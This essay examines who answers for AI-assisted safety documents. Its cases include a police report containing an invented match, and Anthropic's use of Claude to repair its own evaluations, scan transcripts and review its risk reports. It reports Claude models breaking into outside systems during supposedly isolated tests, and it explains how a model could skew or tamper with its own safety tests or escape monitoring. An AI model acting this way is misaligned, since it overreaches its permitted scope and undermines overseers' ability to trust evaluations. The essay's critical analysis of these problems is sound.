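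The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told Cooke's inspectors that the force had not used AI to prepare the report. He repeated this to the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee on 6 January 2026. Days later he wrote to the committee to correct his statement, saying he had believed the match came from a Google search and had only just learned it came from Copilot. The home secretary said on 14 January that she had no confidence in him, and he retired that month.

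If Guildford's explanation is true, he asked how the error happened and received the wrong answer. He would still have failed the second condition for answerability, which is being able to explain the document's basis. By January the invented match was a national controversy, yet the head of the force could not tell MPs where it came from. A column in the draft giving the source of each claim could have settled the question in minutes, and might have prompted someone to check the match in October.

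### What the police watchdog alleges

The Independent Office for Police Conduct, or IOPC, investigates serious complaints about the police. It told five people on 26 August 2026 that it was investigating their conduct. It considered that three of them may have committed gross misconduct, which is misconduct serious enough to justify dismissal. Their roles correspond to three levels of work on the document:

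- **The person who searched.** A staff member allegedly obtained inaccurate information from AI searches and then did nothing to help keep it out of briefings.
- **The officer who compiled it.** A senior officer who took the lead in putting the report together allegedly failed to ensure that it was accurate. The officer may also have misrepresented some information and mishandled sensitive intelligence.
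- **The chief who oversaw it.** Guildford may have had oversight of the report and may have failed to ensure that such an influential document received enough scrutiny.

The other two, both senior officers, face investigation for possible lower-level misconduct. One allegedly failed to oversee the operation diligently enough or to treat Maccabi's fans impartially. The allegations against the other concern oversight of the report and unbalanced references to the fans.

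These are allegations, and the IOPC says that serving notices does not necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings. It will decide at the end of its investigation whether anyone has a case to answer, and does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026. The Jewish Chronicle's *Former West Midlands Police chief investigated for ‘gross misconduct’* (2026) emphasised the invented match, but the allegations mostly concern accuracy, balance and oversight, and only the staff member's case is mainly about AI.

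The IOPC also says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the ban. This is hard to reconcile with Cooke's dates, unless the IOPC means the decision to keep the ban after the second look. The difference could matter to the people under investigation, because an error that caused the ban is more serious than one that helped defend it.

Investigating all three levels makes it less likely that the staff member will become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for everybody above them. The allegation against that person is also narrower than having used AI, and depends partly on what they did after the search, such as whether they warned the officer compiling the report that nobody had verified the result. An employer could make such warnings easier by requiring staff to mark unchecked findings.

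### Comparing the two cases

The two documents do differently on the four conditions for answerability.

| Condition | Nimrod safety case | West Midlands Police report |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable | Yes, but the public learned most of the names only from the review, three years after the crash | Yes, the silver commander prepared it, with approval from the top of the force |
| Able to explain its basis | Badly: QinetiQ had read none of the reports, and the ministry's team had not read them carefully | Badly: the chief constable first denied that AI was involved, and the officer's original notes were gone |
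| Power and time to change or refuse it | Mostly: the work took nearly four years and the signatories could have refused, but Walsh had too little support | Power, yes; probably enough time to check the match, though the force was working under public pressure |
| Forum with possible consequences | A review that could question people but not punish them, and a police investigation that led to no trial | Inspectors, MPs and a watchdog whose findings can lead to dismissal |

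Naming the people responsible was easy in both cases. The second condition failed most clearly, because the signatories approved documents whose contents they did not know well enough. They had more power than Holt and, in the Nimrod case, far more time, and they could have read the reports or sent the work back. More time would probably have made little difference to people who already believed that the aircraft was safe.

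Cooke reported on the police errors less than three months after the police report that contained them, whereas Haddon-Cave's findings came more than four years after the Nimrod safety case was finished. The ban was already a national controversy, journalists obtained a copy of the police report, and a false match is easy for an outsider to understand. Nobody outside the Nimrod project had any reason to ask about Hazard H73 until the aircraft caught fire.

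These cases became public because something went badly wrong. Consultants may have written many sound safety cases that nobody investigated, so the Nimrod case cannot show how often delegation fails. One invented match cannot show how often AI searches put errors into police reports. Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were, because an investigator who knows that a duct caused a fire will look for the duct among the hazards.

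The cases also can't show which rule would have prevented the errors. Cooke's list contains seven errors that he did not trace to AI, but there is no version prepared without Copilot to compare the report with. The cases do show that several layers of approval can fail together, including an adviser whose only job was to be independent. This matters for any system that relies on adding another signature.

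### AI drafting in nuclear licensing

Public bodies and companies are using AI in larger safety decisions, usually promising that people will check the results. In July 2025 Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced it was working with Microsoft on a tool to draft the engineering and safety reports in applications for nuclear licences. The laboratory said that the tool puts documents together but does not do the safety analysis, and that people check what it writes. The Department of Energy also plans to have experts refine AI drafts.

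The company that applies for the licence remains responsible for the application. US regulations have long required one of its officers to sign the application under oath, and the information in it must be complete and accurate in every way that matters. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff then review the application. Formally, this arrangement meets most of the four conditions, but an officer who swears to an application of several thousand pages has to rely on other people's reading of it. The stated checks also don't specify how long the experts spend on each draft.

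The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry, objects that licensing involves more than producing documents. Engineers discover problems with a design while working out how to justify it, so a tool that writes the justification for them may remove the part of the process that makes a plant safer. The safety researcher Tim Kelly similarly warned human authors against treating a document as the goal of a safety case, and Haddon-Cave quoted that warning to the nuclear industry in 2017.

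The objection is stronger when the tool writes arguments than when it moves existing analysis into a regulator's format. Haddon-Cave complained that some military safety cases were so mechanical that secretaries at consultancies had prepared them. If AI did only mechanical work, engineers might have more time to think about the plant. But reformatting is hard to separate from writing arguments, because choosing which earlier analysis applies to a new reactor is an engineering judgement.

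### The US drug regulator's assistant

The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its staff, in June 2025. The agency said Elsa could summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and help with reviews of clinical trial plans. The following month, CNN reported that employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones. The FDA's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa could hallucinate like other language models. The commissioner said staff did not have to use it.

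In December 2025 the agency added AI tools that can carry out multi-step tasks, including parts of the review that products go through before they go on sale. It described the tools as optional and subject to human oversight.

FDA reviewers still sign their reviews, and an official signs the decision on whether to approve a drug. Making Elsa optional protects a reviewer who distrusts it, but it doesn't let a patient or a drug company know whether a particular summary of side effects came from Elsa. The term "human oversight" is also vague about what the reviewer checks. A reviewer could open every study that Elsa cites and still miss a side effect that its summary omits.

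### AI-drafted transport rules

The US Department of Transportation has planned to use AI to write regulations. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the department had shown its staff how Google's Gemini could draft rules, and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department aimed to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. According to meeting notes obtained by ProPublica, its general counsel said the department wanted "good enough" rules and did not need perfect ones.

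That standard seems harder to justify for aircraft, gas pipelines and trains carrying toxic chemicals, which the department also regulates, than it might be for a rule about forms. A badly worded requirement in these areas could injure people long after it is written. Some employees told ProPublica that they were worried about errors for this reason.

The transport secretary or the head of an agency within the department signs a finished rule. For most rules, the department must also publish a proposal, invite comments from the public and respond to the significant ones. A court can strike down a rule that the department cannot justify. These checks are older than AI and apply whether a person or an AI wrote the draft.

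Public comment is a better check on missing hazards than a second signature from someone who read the same draft. A train driver or pipeline inspector may know of a danger that isn't in Gemini's draft and that the department's lawyers didn't consider. The Nimrod's maintenance crews might also have pointed out a missed danger if anyone had asked them. The department would need someone with enough time and technical knowledge to recognise which comments require a change to the rule.

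## AI developers' reports on the safety of their own models

AI companies now use their models to help produce the evidence for safety reports about those same models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes how the developer tested it. A risk report covers several models and argues, much as a safety case does, that their danger is acceptable. A model that helps with its own system card is working on a document about itself, unlike a chatbot that drafts a hazard analysis for a resin plant it has no part in running.

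### What Anthropic has disclosed

In the system card for its Claude Opus 4.6 model, released in February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". It acknowledged that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A misaligned model is one that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

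The passage is more informative than most AI disclosures in medical journals, but it doesn't specify which tests Claude repaired, how many of its changes a person checked, or whether Claude drafted any of the card.

Anthropic gave two reasons for thinking the risk was not significant. It believed that its usual training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because the search relied on tests that the model had helped to repair, although outside testers ran some of the evaluations. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique posted on an online forum, makes the same objection but also calls Anthropic more transparent than any other leading developer. A reader would need to know which conclusions still hold without the tests that the model worked on.

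### How a model can distort the evidence about itself

If a model helps to build or mark its own safety test, the test can share the model's weaknesses. In a hypothetical example, a model gives dangerous answers to 20 of 1,000 test questions. An unrelated grader that overlooks one dangerous answer in ten would report about 18. But the model may have given most of those answers because it failed to recognise them as dangerous, so if it marked the test itself, it might overlook 15 and report five. The developer's report would then give a rate of 0.5% instead of 2%, with no visible sign of the error.

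This can happen even if a model has no hidden goals. A model with hidden goals could also tamper with its tests deliberately, a possibility Anthropic considered unlikely.

Developers also have a commercial interest in finding their models safe, because an unfavourable finding can delay a release or require expensive safeguards. This may affect how even honest engineers look for mistakes. If a result makes the model look surprisingly dangerous just before a launch, they will probably investigate and find any bug that caused it. They have less reason to investigate a result that makes it look surprisingly safe. A report could therefore be too reassuring even if the AI assistant used in the analysis made errors equally often in both directions.

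### Speed, coverage and consistency

Developers have good reasons to use AI anyway, most obviously the volume of material. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 550 people a year.

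Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from people whose job was to attack the safeguards, and 62 from others. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate attacks, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

By that account, the staff read only what the model had flagged, so they would not have seen anything it missed. Sampling the rest could have left many harmful exchanges undetected. Finding none in 3,000 random exchanges would suggest that harmful ones made up less than about 0.1% of the total, which could still be 133,000. A better check would be to count how many of the deliberate attacks the model failed to flag.

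Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, omitted this hazard. The company later wrote that it "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised the risk level it had reported in February from very low to low.

Disclosing incidents quickly can also make the report less complete. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose them quickly and had relied on an AI-run search, which missed a set of relevant transcripts. Staff discovered the omission in August while collecting records for an outside evaluator, which led them to a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.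 A simpler scan flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found no other incident as serious.

The fourth incident, in January, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic published that model's system card the following month without knowing about the incident. Using more AI eventually gave better coverage than any team of people could have, but it was the outside request that exposed the gap.

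Automation may also outperform large groups of people at finding weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company aimed to build a system that could find at least as many ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters as the hundreds of people in its bounty programme. It reported meeting this goal in October 2026, three months early.

Outside AI development, Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes how the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a full day. If staff used to spend some of that time checking the report, the faster process may have reduced the checking too.

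One argument for using a model to review transcripts is that it can apply the same instructions to each one, while human reviewers get tired, and they disagree, as the two ethicists in the test by Hey and colleagues did. But a model with a blind spot will miss the same kind of problem in every transcript, whereas a second human reader might notice what the first one missed.

### Who approves the reports

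Anthropic used to put more names on its risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and the two colleagues who reviewed it internally. The title pages of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) and its August successor carry only the company's name. In the system card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic also writes as a company, introducing its finding that catastrophic risks remain low as "our overall conclusion".

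According to the Opus 4.6 card, specialist teams tested the model and wrote a report, a separate internal team criticised the report, and the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decided which safeguards the model needed. The card gives these roles without names. The chief executive is publicly known, but an outsider who doubted one of the biology results would not know whom to ask.

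Naming the people behind a safety assessment matters more when standard tests can no longer settle the question, because readers can rerun some benchmarks but cannot ask anonymous employees to explain their judgments. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the scores that Anthropic once used to rule out a higher level of danger from automated AI research. The company therefore relied mainly on staff impressions and an anonymous survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher.

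One reason to leave names out of a risk report is that hundreds of people may have contributed. Another is that naming a few could make them moral crumple zones, blamed for decisions made above them. But Anthropic's report on its public benefits has a foreword by Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, who wrote that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". A risk report could name someone at the front for the same reason.

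Senior people sometimes answer in public. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin, including one about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress. The letter described incidents of Claude hacking outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later backed away from that statement. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, replied to Calvin at length, accepted that the matter could have been handled better and took responsibility. By Bovens's definition, this is closer to volunteering an explanation than to being held to account, because Amodei could have ignored the complaint.

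### A review by the model under assessment

Anthropic also had Claude review a draft of the August risk report. The model it used, Mythos 5, is one of the two that the report's section on misalignment mainly concerns. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out what the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. According to The Next Web, it opens by disclosing the conflict of interest ("I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models") and describes the misalignment section as largely faithful.

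It then makes three criticisms:

- One part of the section is "more reassuring than the full record supports".
- A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some test material had leaked into the training data.
- Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, when it could have published a less detailed version.

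Anthropic published the review, called the criticisms fair, and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail had there been more time. The review also disclosed that the decision to raise the rating for misalignment risk from very low to low "was genuinely contested inside the company". Readers would not have guessed this from the report, which was written in a single corporate voice.

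Claude's criticisms are useful because people can check them against the records, regardless of what produced them. Its general endorsement is much less useful, since a model with a blind spot about its own behaviour would probably endorse the draft too. Claude cannot be held accountable for what it wrote, but the people who agreed with its criticisms and published the report without making the changes can be. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for them than it was for Dana Holt, the temporary manager, because the company presumably chose its own deadline.

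Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when its system card for Opus 4.7 included comments from an earlier model, Mythos Preview. The comments also mentioned time pressure.

### What an outside reviewer could check

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the August report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They could judge whether the conclusions followed from the evidence it presented and identify what the public version left out. They could not tell from the report alone whether the underlying tests worked or whether Claude had summarised the results correctly.

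The METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they also came to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic, none of which affected its conclusions.

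METR's next reviews, in November, drew on far more of Anthropic's private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The previous review, published in October, was unredacted, but its reviewers had limited access.

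The redactions affect what the public can learn. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's article, reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate of just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement may well have been true, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. The speed of AI research bears on one of the company's danger thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early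 warning threshold.

For its March review of a report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages hidden from the public and a draft of the internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) found that part of the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works alongside some of them in a shared research centre. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR. Amodei promised in September to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Anthropic can also revoke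 that promise.

METR's published criticisms suggest that its social ties haven't made it ineffective. But Gyges is right about authority. METR can embarrass Anthropic, which counts as a consequence in Bovens's sense, but it can't fine the company or stop a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's own governance, can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when the August report appeared.

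### Who would answer for a false statement

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can sue to impose. The developer is responsible for a statement whether an employee or a model wrote it. The Act requires large developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved in their assessments, but not the extent to which AI was.

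SB 53 makes an exception for statements that the developer made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. No court seems to have decided how this exception applies to statements drafted by AI. A company that published a model's summary of test results without anyone reading the results might have acted in good faith, but it would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable. The exception therefore gives developers a reason to keep records of who checked what.

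Proving that a statement is false may be difficult. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify or falsify. A statement such as "the risk is low" is a judgement rather than a factual claim like "the filters ran on all traffic", so a prosecutor would probably have to show that nobody at the company believed it or that the evidence plainly contradicted it.

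SB 53 also penalises large developers that break the safety framework they publish under it, so the framework's wording matters. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy. Amodei defends the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, the promises the state can enforce are weaker than the ones the public is more likely to read.

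New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lets the state's attorney general sue large developers for false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It too holds the company responsible rather than the person who approved the text.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to addressing individual responsibility. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to defining who is responsible for managing serious risks at every level of the organisation, and to giving those people adequate resources. The commitment on resources is unusual, although the code doesn't require companies to publish anyone's name. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding, and a company that gives regulators incorrect or misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide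 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary and would not itself make anyone legally answerable for a false safety statement. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

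A stock market listing could make individuals legally liable for a developer's false safety claims. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has filed the registration document that US law requires before a company sells shares to the public. The company's chief executive, finance chiefs and most of its directors have to sign such a document. If it contains a materially false statement when it takes effect, investors can sue the company and everyone who signed. The individuals, unlike the company, can defend themselves by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. If Anthropic repeated a false safety claim in that document, the signatories could owe damages to shareholders, but not to anyone the model had harmed.

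| Rule | Who answers for a false statement | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice, with the AI Act | The company; roles defined internally | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| White House accord | No one, under the accord itself | None in law |
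| US securities law, for a share offering | The company, its directors and the officers who sign | Damages to investors |

### Company and AI bylines on research papers

AI companies differ in whose name they put on their scientific papers. Quanta Magazine reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026) that OpenAI signs papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as the author.

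OpenAI's paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a geometry problem, lists "OpenAI" as its only author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, says the blog had credited the researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people at the end of the process. Crediting the company may be fair, but it recreates the problem of many hands. From the byline, a reader with a question about one step knows only which company to contact, though the people who checked the proof are probably best able to answer.

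A byline that lists Claude usefully tells readers what produced the work, but gives them nobody to question. They can ask Claude about the argument, but it will construct a new answer and may not be able to report why an earlier session took a particular step. Most publishers would reject such a byline because they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which, like the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, rules out AI authors.

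As a compromise, four physicists listed Kevin Weil of OpenAI as a co-author of a February 2026 physics paper "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2, which they had used extensively. Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett describe the case in *What does generative AI mean for science?* Weil can answer correspondence about the paper, but the physicists who worked with the model are more likely to be able to explain the result.

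It was clearer whom to contact about November's proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced the proof in four pages on his own website, saying he had worked with Claude. He also released 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. No one could explain that many lines from memory, but other mathematicians could run the check themselves instead of relying on his explanation. Nobody can run a program to confirm that a model's catastrophic risk is low, so readers of a safety report need someone to question more than readers of the proof do.
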